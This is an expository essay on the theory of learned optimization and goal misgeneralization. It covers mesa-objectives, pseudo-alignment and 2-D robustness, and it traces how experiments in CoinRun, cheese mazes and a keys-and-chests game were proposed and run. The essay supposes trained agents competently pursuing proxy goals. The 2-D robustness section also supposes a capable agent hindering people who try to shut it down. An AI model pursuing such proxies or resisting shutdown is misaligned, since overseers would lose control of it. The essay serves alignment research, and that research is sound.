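# How the theory of learned optimization shaped experiments on goal misgeneralization

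## The vocabulary of learned optimization and the failure it predicted

Goal misgeneralization is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in situations unlike its training but pursues something other than what the training rewarded. The name dates from 2022, but much of the thinking behind it goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. That theoretical paper described a narrower worry, that a trained network might itself be an optimizer, with an objective that agrees with the training objective only on the training data. From 2021 on, researchers looked for a failure of this sort by training agents in small video games, and they found it. They have since argued over how much they can learn from those games about optimizers inside networks.

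### Agents, rewards and levels

Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment such as a game. At every step it receives an observation, takes an action and collects a reward, a number that the designer has attached to certain events. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions (strictly, into a probability for each action), and in this work the policy is a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, over and over, in whatever direction seems to raise the total reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define the expected total, or return, of a policy π in a level ℓ as

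$$V^R(\pi;\ell)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here R gives the reward for passing from state s_t to state s_{t+1} by action a_t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training uses the reward function to adjust the network's parameters. Afterwards the parameters stay fixed, and the network continues to turn observations into actions whether or not anyone still computes the reward.

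*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game. In each level, or layout, the agent's character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles between them that kill the character on contact. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. An algorithm builds each level from a number called the seed, so researchers can create as many levels as they like. This method, called procedural generation, is meant to keep the agent from memorizing a handful of layouts. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes a suite of such games, recommends training on 500 levels and then measuring the agent's score on levels it has not seen.

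Unseen levels from the same generator are still of the same kind. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is at the far right in all of them. A distribution shift is a larger change, in which test situations differ systematically from training situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model it as a change in the probabilities of different levels, so a kind of level that was rare or absent in training may be nearly all that the agent meets later. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known problem that such changes expose in image classifiers and other models that learn from labelled examples. In shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature, such as the grass behind most photographed cows, that predicts the right answer in training but not under changed conditions.

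### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues begin by separating what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. Every trained network has been optimized, but it may not perform optimization itself. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system".

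Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training networks, meets the definition of an optimizer because it searches through possible parameter values for ones that do better on the training objective. A route planner that compares possible routes by length also meets it. A bottle cap does not, because it runs no search, even though someone who saw only the results could describe it as maximizing the amount of water kept in the bottle. A human designer did the searching earlier, by looking through possible shapes for one that would hold the water in. On this account, image classifiers mostly resemble the cap, because training has reduced their errors and they apply the result without optimizing anything themselves.

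The bottle cap example supports a claim central to much of the later dispute, that being an optimizer depends on a system's internal structure and not on its input-output behaviour. If that is right, two systems could respond identically to every input and only one of them be an optimizer. Behaviour may still count as evidence, since Hubinger and colleagues expect an optimizer's behaviour to look more like a coherent attempt to move the world in some direction. But under their definition, a behavioural test, however long, can provide only evidence that a system is an optimizer.

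Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN as an example of a neural network that performs optimization. TreeQN is a game-playing network that builds a tree of predicted future states and uses it to work out how good each action is. Its designers put that search in by hand, but Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that training might produce something comparable without anyone asking for it. The training algorithm would then be the base optimizer, and the trained network would be the mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the trained network is one level below the training algorithm instead of one above.) The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, considered as an algorithm that searches, and they warn against picturing it as a small agent inside the network.

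*Risks from Learned Optimization* suggested that learned optimizers were likely to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. It also suggested that varied environments would probably favour them, since search can find a good action for a case that no stored rule covers.

### Three objectives in one maze

Saying that a network is "trying" to do something can mean several things, and the paper gives each a separate name. It uses a toy example to distinguish them. An agent moves through mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. The doors in all the training mazes happen to be red, so reaching a door is the same as reaching something red.

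The base objective is the criterion by which training selects a model, which here is reaching a door. The designers wrote it, so they can look it up. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses in its own search, and nobody writes it. If the trained network plans routes through the maze and prefers those that end at something red, its mesa-objective is reaching red things. A network that does no planning has no mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is the one the system appears to pursue, judging by its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues define it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

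Suppose that two networks, placed in a maze with red objects that are not doors, both go to the red objects, but by different internal routes:

| | Plans routes and ranks them by whether they end at something red | Applies fixed rules for turning toward red |
|---|---|---|
| Base objective | Reach a door | Reach a door |
| Mesa-objective | Reach something red | None |
| Behavioral objective | Reach something red | Reach something red |

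Arguably every object has a behavioral objective, because one can always write down an objective that awards 1 for doing exactly what the object does and 0 for anything else. For a bottle cap, that is about the best objective available, and it is useless. A behavioral objective becomes informative when a short description, such as "reaches red things", predicts what the system will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

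For the case where the network does search, and on the simplifying assumption that it finds the best policy by its own lights, the paper sets out the relation between base objective and mesa-objective in two lines:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

The training algorithm chooses parameters θ by how well the resulting policy π_θ scores on the base objective. The network arrives at that policy using its mesa-objective, O_mesa. But O_mesa does not appear in the expression on the left, so training does not act on it directly. Any mesa-objective that leads to the same behaviour in the training mazes earns the same score there. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Outer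 alignment is the older problem of writing a base objective that captures what the designers want. If the designers of the maze task care about doors, their base objective is correct, but inner alignment can still fail.

### Pseudo-alignment and the three outcomes

The paper calls a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different data distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two agree on the training data but not on all the data that might come later. Scores during training can't distinguish the two cases.

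Now change the mazes. The doors are blue, and red objects that are not doors lie about. One possibility is that the agent goes to the blue doors as reliably as it once went to the red ones, in which case it had learned the objective its designers had in mind. Or it may stop functioning, and wander or get stuck, because nothing in training prepared it for blue doors. The remaining possibility is that it makes its way through each new maze without trouble and arrives at a red object. That is the outcome the paper is about. Redness was a proxy, something that went along with reward in training and can come apart from it elsewhere, and the agent has kept its skill at mazes while following the proxy. (The breakdown gets only a footnote in the paper, which is a little surprising given how much later work went into ruling it out.)

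*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a short proof that this failure can happen. The proof assumes two objectives, U and Ũ, that have exactly the same optimal policies in every training situation. It also assumes that in some situation outside training, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. An agent that is capable at pursuing Ũ everywhere will then follow policies in training that are optimal for both objectives, so it also counts as capable at U there. A training process that may return any agent capable at U in training may therefore return this one, which will competently do the wrong thing in that outside situation.

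The word "may" matters because the proof allows training to return any agent that qualifies. But real training algorithms and architectures favour some solutions over others, and these biases could favour doors as easily as redness. The proof does not determine which of the three outcomes a given network will produce, or how often, so researchers have to train one and change the maze to find out.

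### Two-dimensional robustness

Engineers tend to treat robustness as a single quantity, how far performance on the base objective falls when conditions change. In a changed maze, an agent stuck against a wall and an agent standing beside a red object would get the same score, since neither has reached a door. The score would therefore hide the difference that changing the maze is meant to reveal.

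*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note, proposed measuring robustness on two axes, the first being whether a system's capabilities survive a change of conditions and the second whether its objective stays aligned with the base objective. The team behind the learned-optimization paper had used the idea among themselves but found no place for it. The jammed agent fails on the first axis, while the agent beside the red object remains capable but fails on the second.

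When the robustness of capabilities and objectives is measured separately, more robustness is not always better. Capability that carries over to new situations is useful only to the extent that the right objective carries over too, and Mikulik suggests that for some systems one might prefer total confusion to competent pursuit of the wrong objective. The objective failure seems more dangerous because the system can still use its abilities to pursue the wrong objective. A sufficiently capable agent might hinder people who tried to shut it down, if its abilities extended to that kind of situation, while a confused agent would not be able to. Mikulik connects this to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's earlier distinction between benign and malign failures.

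Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) argue in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable agent brings only the risk of accidents. This seems broadly right, but accidents can be serious too. An incompetent controller in a chemical plant could do more harm than a competent maze agent that wrongly pursues red objects. The argument concerns what happens as capability grows. Experiments in toy mazes can show that the failure exists, but they show little about how bad it would be.

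Mikulik conceded that the two axes had no obvious metrics, while the single-number view has clear ones. A reader posting as William_S suggested measuring capability by inferring a reward function from what the system does in the new conditions, then counting the training steps a fresh system needs to do equally well on that function. A higher count would mean that the original system was more capable.

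Others doubted that capability failures and objective failures can be separated at all. In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for a capability failure that could not equally pass for an objective failure. The reply described a robot that plans its movements by searching for a path that scores well on a reward function its engineers wrote. In difficult surroundings, the search often gets stuck on a poor path. The reward function in the code has not changed, so the fault must lie with capability. But anyone who saw only the path and assumed that the robot had planned perfectly would infer a different reward function. Separating the two kinds of failure from behaviour alone therefore requires some assumption about how good the planning was. The defender of the distinction accepted this, but replied that in practice people have more evidence than behaviour in one setting.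 For instance, they can retrain a system slightly and see whether the missing ability appears. That is probably enough for clear cases like the maze, but much less reliable for intermediate ones.

Langosco and colleagues call the failure on the objective axis goal misgeneralization, a name they took from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Shah, Varma and colleagues. Langosco and colleagues define it as a failure in which an agent earns low reward after the change of conditions because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some other reward. They call the reward it trained on the "intended objective" and keep "behavioral objective" for the one it appears to pursue. An earlier version of their work called the failure "objective robustness failure".

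### The failure and its suspected cause

That definition doesn't mention search, and neither would an outside observer's description of the red-door maze. *Malign Generalization without Internal Search* (Barnett, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with an imagined lunar lander. The landing pad is always red during training, although the pair of flags around it is what actually marks it as a pad. The agent learns a few if-then rules: if red ground lies to the left, fire the thrusters to drift left; if it lies directly below, descend. When the agent later encounters a blue pad and a crater painted red, it steers smoothly into the crater. It behaves capably toward the wrong end, even though its program compares no plans and contains no objective that could be misaligned.

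Barnett then argued that such rule-followers need not stay simple, since their rules could call on powerful subroutines, some of which might themselves search. Hubinger replied in the comments that he thought this more elaborate agent was just an optimizer whose objective depends on which rule applies. He granted that one can build small examples like the simple lander. He still suspected that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk would require optimization, but said he was fairly uncertain.

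Experiments can therefore test whether trained agents fail in this way and whether internal search causes the failure. Researchers can make progress on the first question by training an agent, changing the levels and watching where it goes. Shah and colleagues framed their definition to suit this kind of work, so it requires behaviour consistent with an unintended goal but doesn't require the agent to represent that goal internally.

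The question about search requires more evidence, because an experimenter would have to show both that the network searches and that the objective guiding the search is what went wrong. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that this would be hard, because researchers could see little of what happens inside networks and had no general, precise definition of "optimizer". They had assumed throughout that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they said in a footnote that it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for that.

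## What the first proposals said an experiment should show

Hubinger and colleagues made their theory public on 5 June 2019. By early October, Hubinger and Barnett had published three designs for experiments that might produce the failure the theory predicted. None came with results. They still matter because they set out what would count as a demonstration before anyone had an agent to examine, and because the team that ran the first experiments took two of its four games from them.

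### Several goals that fit the same reward

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) came out of research at OpenAI and lists five experiments. Hubinger called it mostly a brain dump and said readers could pursue any of the ideas without asking. The later games follow the proposal headed "objective unidentifiability", which means that the training data fit several objectives equally well and so do not determine which one the agent learns.

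In the proposed experiment, researchers build an environment with several simple, obvious objectives that would explain the reward equally well. They train an agent there by reinforcement learning, then put it in environments where those objectives call for different actions. They record which objective the agent pursues and under what conditions, looking especially for an agent that competently pursues a proxy while earning little of the true reward. Hubinger also suggested changing the network's size or built-in biases to see whether the agent then pursues a different proxy.

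Hubinger gave two reasons for running the experiment. Knowing which proxies agents tend to pick up would show which forms of pseudo-alignment are most likely, and a clear example would help persuade people that inner alignment is a real problem. Studying proxies requires many small, controlled comparisons, whereas persuasion needs one example that a sceptic finds realistic. Shah, who had independently drafted a similar proposal, cared mostly about persuasion. In the Alignment Newsletter of 7 October 2019, Shah preferred something as complex as the building game Minecraft and was less excited about finding out why agents pick up particular proxies, partly because Shah doubted that any distinct part of a network would compute the objective.

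Another experiment on Hubinger's list would have tested more directly what is inside the network. The agent sees the reward from its previous step as part of each observation, and after training the experimenter falsifies that signal. Hubinger explained in the comments that an agent with its goal written into its parameters should either keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both the old reward and the false one. If the agent has instead learned to consult the signal for its goal, it should abandon the old reward and pursue the false one. For comparison, Hubinger wanted one agent that never sees its reward and another that sees in advance the reward each possible action would bring. The games that Langosco and colleagues eventually built don't include this test. They distinguish goals by where the agent goes, which gives little information about how the network stores them.

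### The maze with the moved arrow

On 23 September 2019 Hubinger published a longer post that developed the unidentifiability idea into a single experiment. The post describes an inner alignment failure as a case where capabilities generalize but the objective does not, and uses mazes as an example. In training, the mazes are small and a green arrow marks the end of each. The test maze is larger, and the arrow is not at the end.

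The larger maze tests whether the agent has learned to solve mazes in general, and the moved arrow tests what it has learned to head for. The possible outcomes are the same as in the red-door maze, with the arrow in place of redness. Shah thought an ordinary recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier steps) would more likely than not simply break down in the larger maze.

Hubinger thought the experiment needed an environment full of proxies that are hard to tell apart in training, and a network able to learn internal search. Most of the detailed requirements concern the environment:

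- The experimenter has to know the likely proxies in advance, since otherwise nobody can build test levels that separate them. Hubinger remarked that this is also the worry about very advanced systems, whose surroundings may contain too many proxies for anyone to check.
- The setting should be natural enough that the result can't be put down to an artificial construction.
- Ideally the proxies should differ in ways that test a hypothesis. Hubinger's was that models gravitate toward proxies that are easier for them to optimize and simpler to specify in terms of what they observe.

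The first two requirements are hard to meet together, because a natural environment tends to have more proxies than anyone can list. Hubinger's best guess for a suitable environment was a physics sandbox, with Minecraft and simple grid worlds as alternatives, and he expected finding one to take up much of the project.

Hubinger also predicted in the post which kind of proxy experimenters would see first. A cleaning robot rewarded for how clean the room is might come to value sweeping, which makes rooms clean as a side effect. Or it might come to value dirt in the dustpan, and clean the room because that is the best way to get some. Hubinger expected the sweeping kind to appear first, since a robot that cleans in order to collect dirt has to plan further ahead. One commenter found the dustpan example confusing, because putting dirt in the dustpan seemed to be what makes the room clean. In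 the Alignment Newsletter, Shah singled out a simpler pattern as likely to work even with the systems of 2019. In this pattern, the designers want Y, but the agent has to do X to get Y during training, so it learns to pursue X.

### When the result would be trivial

Hubinger saw a weakness in all this. Suppose an experimenter builds the training levels so that two reward functions, R and R′, pay the same amount at every step the agent can take there. The training algorithm works from observations, actions and rewards, so it has nothing that could tell R from R′. Run it twice with the same random numbers, once with each reward function, and it produces the same network:

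$$R(s,a,s')=R'(s,a,s')\ \text{for every step met in training}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \theta_R=\theta_{R'}$$

If two reward functions, R and R′, require incompatible behavior at test time, a single network must do badly on at least one of them. The experimenter therefore learns little by naming R as the intended objective and finding that the agent follows R′.

Whether an agent in the maze has misgeneralized depends on which feature is called the goal and which the proxy. One reader of Hubinger's larger maze could not tell whether the agent was supposed to reach the exit or the arrow. Langosco and colleagues in effect swapped the roles when they turned the idea into a game. Hubinger's designers want the agent to reach a place, and the visible marker is the proxy. In the game, the reward is for a visible object, a piece of cheese, and the proxy is the corner where the cheese always lies in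 training. Their agent went to the corner, which counts as goal misgeneralization. Under Hubinger's labels, an agent that goes to the usual place and ignores the marker has done what its designers wanted.

Hubinger still saw value in such an experiment, and wrote that this observation itself contains a good portion of the problem. A designer who rewards the right thing throughout training can end up with an agent that pursues something else. But Hubinger also wanted to show that the failure happens when nobody has deliberately made two rewards match. Shah agreed that deliberately matched cases were not very interesting, and the Alignment Newsletter said it was desirable for the proxies to differ during training. This was a change from *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, which had asked for objectives that explain the reward equally well.

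Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) addressed the same worry in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the 2022 paper. They granted that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin in CoinRun when the coin and the end of the level always went together. They replied that this is what makes the problem hard, and that complex, realistic environments probably also contain proxies that track the reward reliably in training and later stop doing so. The reply is fair, but its second half is a prediction about realistic environments, which toy games can't confirm. Koch and colleagues acknowledged in their list of limitations that the experiments show that the failure exists but do not prove that it will occur in problems of interest.

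The worry that researchers built the failure into the experiment applies less to CoinRun than to the maze. For the maze, the team fixed the cheese in one corner during training, whereas the original game places it at random. They left CoinRun's training levels unchanged. Other researchers had built that game to measure generalization, and the coin already lay at the far right of every level. A respected benchmark therefore contained a perfect proxy for the goal, though nobody had planned to mislead an agent.

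Even when two goals agree exactly in training, an experiment can still show whether the agent stays competent, which goal it follows, and whether a second agent, trained from a different random start, follows the same one. Hubinger's survey of proxies was meant to show which goal an agent follows under which conditions.

### Barnett's keys and chests

Within days of Hubinger's longer post, Barnett published a design in which the two goals do not agree exactly during training. The agent moves around a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it steps onto and can carry any number of them. If it steps onto a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens and both are used up. Any key opens any chest, and an agent without a key can walk over a chest with no effect. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, so the training data contain information that separates the goal of opening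 chests from the goal of collecting keys.

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few keys, many chests | Many keys, few chests |
| Maze | Ordinary size | Much larger than any in training |
| What holds the score down | Finding keys | Finding chests |
| What an agent that only wants keys would earn | Nearly as much as possible | Little or nothing |

Collecting keys works as a proxy in training because chests are common. An agent that walks from key to key will run into chests on the way, so it loses little by not looking for them. Barnett also suggested keeping the training episodes short, so that the agent would almost never run out of keys. He compared the setup to human appetite. Calories were scarce when people evolved, and people still crave them now that they are plentiful, sometimes enough to harm their ability to reproduce.

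The agent's behaviour counts as a failure of the objective only if it navigates the large maze easily and collects many keys while opening few or no chests. Key collecting alone is weak evidence, since even a perfect chest opener needs some keys. Barnett therefore proposed writing two more agents by hand, one with the best policy for collecting keys and one with the best policy for opening chests, and checking which of them the trained agent resembles more. This is a good control because it replaces a judgement about the agent's apparent goal with a comparison against known behaviour. Langosco and colleagues built the game but reported no such comparison.

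A commenter pointed out that the prediction might depend on how much of the maze the agent can see. If it sees the whole maze, it could fairly easily find the best policy, which is to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest. That policy still earns a high reward when keys are plentiful. If the agent sees only the five-by-five patch around it, picking up every key in sight works well throughout training, and at test time the agent would keep collecting keys. The commenter guessed that even then the agent would probably open any chest it came across, and wanted to see results for both versions.

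### Would it show a mesa-optimizer?

Barnett presented the game as a minimal environment for creating a mesa-optimizer. Mikulik, who co-wrote the theory paper, thought it was among the best suggestions so far, but doubted that collecting keys would be enough to qualify an agent as a mesa-optimizer if its policy was too simple. He still wanted someone to build the game, since people would then "have a concrete agent to disagree about". Another commenter asked why internal search mattered at all, when the argument for risk depends only on capabilities generalizing while the objective doesn't. Mikulik answered that the demonstration would be exciting enough as an inner alignment failure, and that he meant only that such a failure does not automatically come with a mesa-optimizer.

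A reply in the same thread suggested the two hand-written agents as a remedy. Comparing an agent's behaviour with theirs would help establish which goal it fits, but can't show that the agent uses search, because a rule-follower might resemble the ideal key collector as closely as a planner does.

In another discussion, Mikulik separated two claims that the theory had conflated. The first, which he was happy to drop, is that trained agents are well described as optimizers. The second, which he regarded as the theory's main claim, is that whatever goals a trained system has are in general distinct from the reward that selected it. He also thought the paper's analysis could have taken a broader view of what causes such failures. Someone who separates the claims this way can treat keys and chests as a test of the main one even if nobody ever finds search inside the agent, but will learn much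 less from it if they think the danger comes specifically from search.

### From the proposals to the games

Nearly two years passed before anyone reported results. The experimenters met through AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects. jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) announced the work on 23 June 2021 in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They said the problem might already seem obvious to alignment researchers, but they hoped to convince the wider machine learning community of it. This aim was the second of Hubinger's two reasons. Shah commented that the experiments had "finally been run".

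Koch and colleagues call the work on learned optimization their main inspiration, though they say they study the failure in general rather than focusing on learned optimizers. Langosco and colleagues say that their cheese maze implements Hubinger's idea and that Barnett first suggested keys and chests. They made the keys and chests environment by adapting Heist, a game from the Procgen suite. They date Hubinger's post to 2020, but this must be a mistake, because the Alignment Newsletter had already summarized it in October 2019.

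The best-known game, CoinRun, came from an existing benchmark rather than from the proposals. According to the 2022 paper's statement of contributions, Koch and Langosco independently thought of demonstrating goal misgeneralization, and Lee Sharkey suggested using the Procgen benchmark and conceived the CoinRun demonstration. David Krueger joined after the first version and proposed the formal definition that the paper uses. Hubinger and Shah both advised the team, so the theorists influenced the project directly as well as through their posts.

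Some of the ideas came from outside the theory of learned optimization. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan for training agents on reward functions learned from their users, appeared about half a year before that theory. Langosco and colleagues explain that the plan used the term "reward-result gap" for a mismatch between a model's training objective and its behavioral objective. One can describe this mismatch without mentioning search.

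The idea of unidentifiability comes from earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Often the behaviour is optimal under several reward functions that would lead to different actions elsewhere, so the observer can't tell which is right without watching the agent in other environments. In the games Koch and colleagues use, the agent has a similar problem, because many reward functions fit the rewards it has received. The parallel suggests, as a remedy, training in environments where those reward functions favour different actions.

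By 2022 the paper stated that it did not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization. In the comments under a later post, *Trying to make a treacherous mesa optimizer*, someone still cited it as evidence of mesa-optimization, and another reader replied by quoting the disclaimer. A commenter who believed they had written the disclaimer then said they now saw the question as a matter of definition, and that one could reasonably call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimizer even if it runs no explicit search. The 2019 definition requires search inside the system, so reliably solving mazes would not be enough to meet it.

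## Training an agent that stays competent in new levels

Researchers can tell which goal an agent is pursuing in a changed level only if the agent can still get around in it. Langosco and colleagues therefore make varied training levels their first prerequisite for goal misgeneralization. They explain that without variety, agents trained by reinforcement learning tend to memorize simple sequences of actions that stop working when conditions change.

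Hubinger and colleagues had also stressed variety, but for a different reason, which was that they expected it to push training toward networks that search. The choice of game and network therefore affected both whether the agent would stay competent and how relevant the result could be to the theory of optimizers inside networks.

### When training should favour search

Hubinger and colleagues start from the hypothesis that doing reliably well in an environment always takes some minimum amount of optimization. They measure optimization in bits, counting one bit each time the set of remaining candidates is halved, so narrowing 1,024 policies down to one takes ten bits. This optimization can happen during training, which tunes the network until good responses are built in, or while the trained network is acting, if it searches for a good action in each situation.

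In 2019, developers mostly used far more computation to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured doing the work during training, which would produce a network of finely tuned heuristics (rules of thumb). Such heuristics are enough for tic-tac-toe, but chess and Go seem to need more, since the best programs of the time relied on a tree search that engineers had written by hand.

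Diversity should favor search over heuristics. A heuristic has to work in every case the network will meet, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current case, and it can do so immediately even if that case never came up in training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a second reason, which is that search can be a compact way to store complicated behaviour. Suppose a network has to output a path through one long maze. A list of every turn would be long, while a general method for solving mazes would be fairly short. A training process with a strong enough bias toward short descriptions might therefore produce a solver for all mazes from just one.

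The network's design also affects whether it learns to search. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it will probably find a search algorithm only if partial versions of it already improve performance. A larger network can represent more algorithms, some of which may search. Memory lets a network store intermediate results and continue a computation over several time steps instead of finishing it before each action. Hubinger and colleagues therefore named recurrent networks, which have this kind of memory, among the designs more likely to produce mesa-optimizers.

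*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a later post, disputes much of this. Modern networks use a fixed amount of computation for each output, and gradient descent only weakly favours short descriptions, so compactness matters less and search seems to need a lot of computation and memory. Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, since they expected a penalty on running time to favour heuristics. If the objection is right, varied levels and a large network may not be enough to produce search.

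### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues reduced the argument from diversity to a small model. An environment contains N different instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Producing a network that can do x bits of search whenever it acts costs f(x) of those bits. Training spreads the remainder, P − f(x), over all N instances, but the network can direct all x bits of its own search at the instance it currently faces. The amount of search that training should favour is then

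$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x,\qquad P-f(x)\ge 0$$

The function f is unspecified. For illustration, let P = 100 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the one before. The slope of the expression is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. But x can't exceed 10, because 10² already uses all of P.

| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x*) | Tuning left for each instance | Total for each instance | Total without any search |
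|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 (the cap) | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two instances, search adds only one percent to what tuning achieves alone. With a hundred instances it gives ten times as much, and training should put its entire budget into search. (The cap takes hold at N = 20.)

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It assumes that one bit of tuning is as useful as one bit of search, and that training finds the best split between them. It also assumes that the amount of training needed to build a search algorithm doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that such an algorithm looks much the same in any environment. The network's computing power also limits how much it can search, perhaps more tightly than the training budget does.

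The model's conclusion probably depends most on the assumption that each instance needs a completely distinct policy. In a platform game, a rule for jumping over gaps helps in every level that has gaps, so the training effort doesn't have to be split among the levels. A hundred thousand such levels might count as only a few instances in the model's sense. Hubinger and colleagues concede that N, the number of instances, is somewhat vague, because one can divide an environment into instances more or less finely.

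Because x² rises smoothly from zero, it also leaves out the difficulty of getting search started. Suppose that any search requires 50 bits of setup, so that f(x) = 50 + x² whenever x is above zero. At N = 10, the best searching network now gets 7.5 bits for each instance, less than the 10 that tuning provides alone, so training should produce no search. At N = 100, search still provides about 7.1 bits for each instance, compared with 1 from tuning alone. Greater diversity still favors search, but the model can't predict how much diversity a real network would need before it began to search.

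### What Procgen measures

Koch, Langosco and their collaborators adapted their main games from the Procgen suite, 16 games that OpenAI researchers built to measure how quickly agents learn and how well they handle unseen levels. In each game the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from outside the set. In almost every game, agents trained on small sets did much worse on the new levels than on their training levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In another test, agents played the same fixed sequence of levels in every episode. They became competent at the first several levels, but shuffling the order revealed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

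Langosco and colleagues normally trained on 100,000 levels, ten times the number at which that gap closed. This was a good way to get an agent whose skills would carry over to new levels. It also made the results harder to dismiss, because an agent trained on a handful of levels might have gone to the wrong place by repeating memorized moves.

It is less clear whether Procgen has the kind of diversity that favours search. Its designers wrote that playing well depends mostly on recognizing the important objects and making the right low-level movements, which seems to require heuristics more than planning. Search is more plausible in the maze games, because their layouts range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 and a good route through one is of little use in another.

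### The network and how it learned

The team trained its agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Their version trains an actor, which is the policy that chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current situation.

PPO lets the agent play for a while, then compares the rewards it received with the critic's estimates. It makes an action more likely in similar situations if the action led to more reward than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. The critic also learns from these rewards, which improves its estimates. PPO limits how far each round of learning can move the policy, since a large change based on a small sample of play can ruin a working policy. With the team's settings, moving an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its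 value at the start of the round brings no further improvement in PPO's training objective.

During play, the actor picks each action directly, without using the critic. A program that predicted the result of each possible action and ranked the results by the critic's estimates would be an optimizer under the 2019 definition. These agents had no such step built in, so if they searched at all, they must have learned to do it inside the network.

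The actor and critic share a convolutional network, the usual design for images, which applies small filters across the picture in layer after layer. Separate final layers then produce the action probabilities and the critic's estimate. Langosco and colleagues based the design on the network from IMPALA, an earlier reinforcement learning system, but left out the recurrent parts that would have given it a memory. The resulting network is feedforward, meaning that information moves only forward through the layers.

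The network also received only the current frame. The first release of CoinRun painted the character's velocity onto the picture, but the Procgen version doesn't, so the agent had no direct information about its speed. Each training run lasted 200 million steps and took about 30 hours on one graphics processor.

These choices only partly satisfied the theory's list. The training was diverse, at least in the sense that it used many different levels. The network had enough capacity to play well, whereas the suite's designers had found that a smaller, older design almost completely failed to train on these games. But the agents lacked memory, one of the features that Hubinger and colleagues thought would help a network learn to search.

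Leaving out memory was normal for this benchmark. Procgen's published settings also omit it, and its designers had found that agents scored about the same on the standard games with or without it. The suite also includes harder variants that require memory, with larger worlds and, in the maze games, a view of only a small patch around the agent. These variants cover CoinRun, Maze and Heist, the three games the team adapted. The team could therefore have run an experiment closer to the theory's conditions, although the agents might have been less competent in it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later studied a network that plans, which they call "a mesa-optimizer model organism", in *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*.

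### Does the agent have to search?

In his 2019 post about the maze with the moved arrow, Hubinger wrote that the agent has to be competent and its network has to do some sort of internal search, because only a network that searches has an objective that can fail to generalize. He thought recurrent networks and transformers, the design behind today's language models, might learn to search by default, though he was not very confident.

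The requirement follows from the theory's definitions, under which only a network that runs a search has a mesa-objective. On this view, an agent that just follows rules can't be used to study misaligned mesa-objectives, however oddly it behaves.

Shah disagreed in the comments, arguing that a network could learn heuristics that don't look like search and still carry over competently to new situations. An observer could then infer a behavioral objective from what the agent does, without assuming that the network stores one. Shah also doubted that an ordinary recurrent network would handle the larger maze, and thought the experiment would need something like SATNet, a network component that solves logical constraints. But an ordinary convolutional network was enough for the games the team eventually used.

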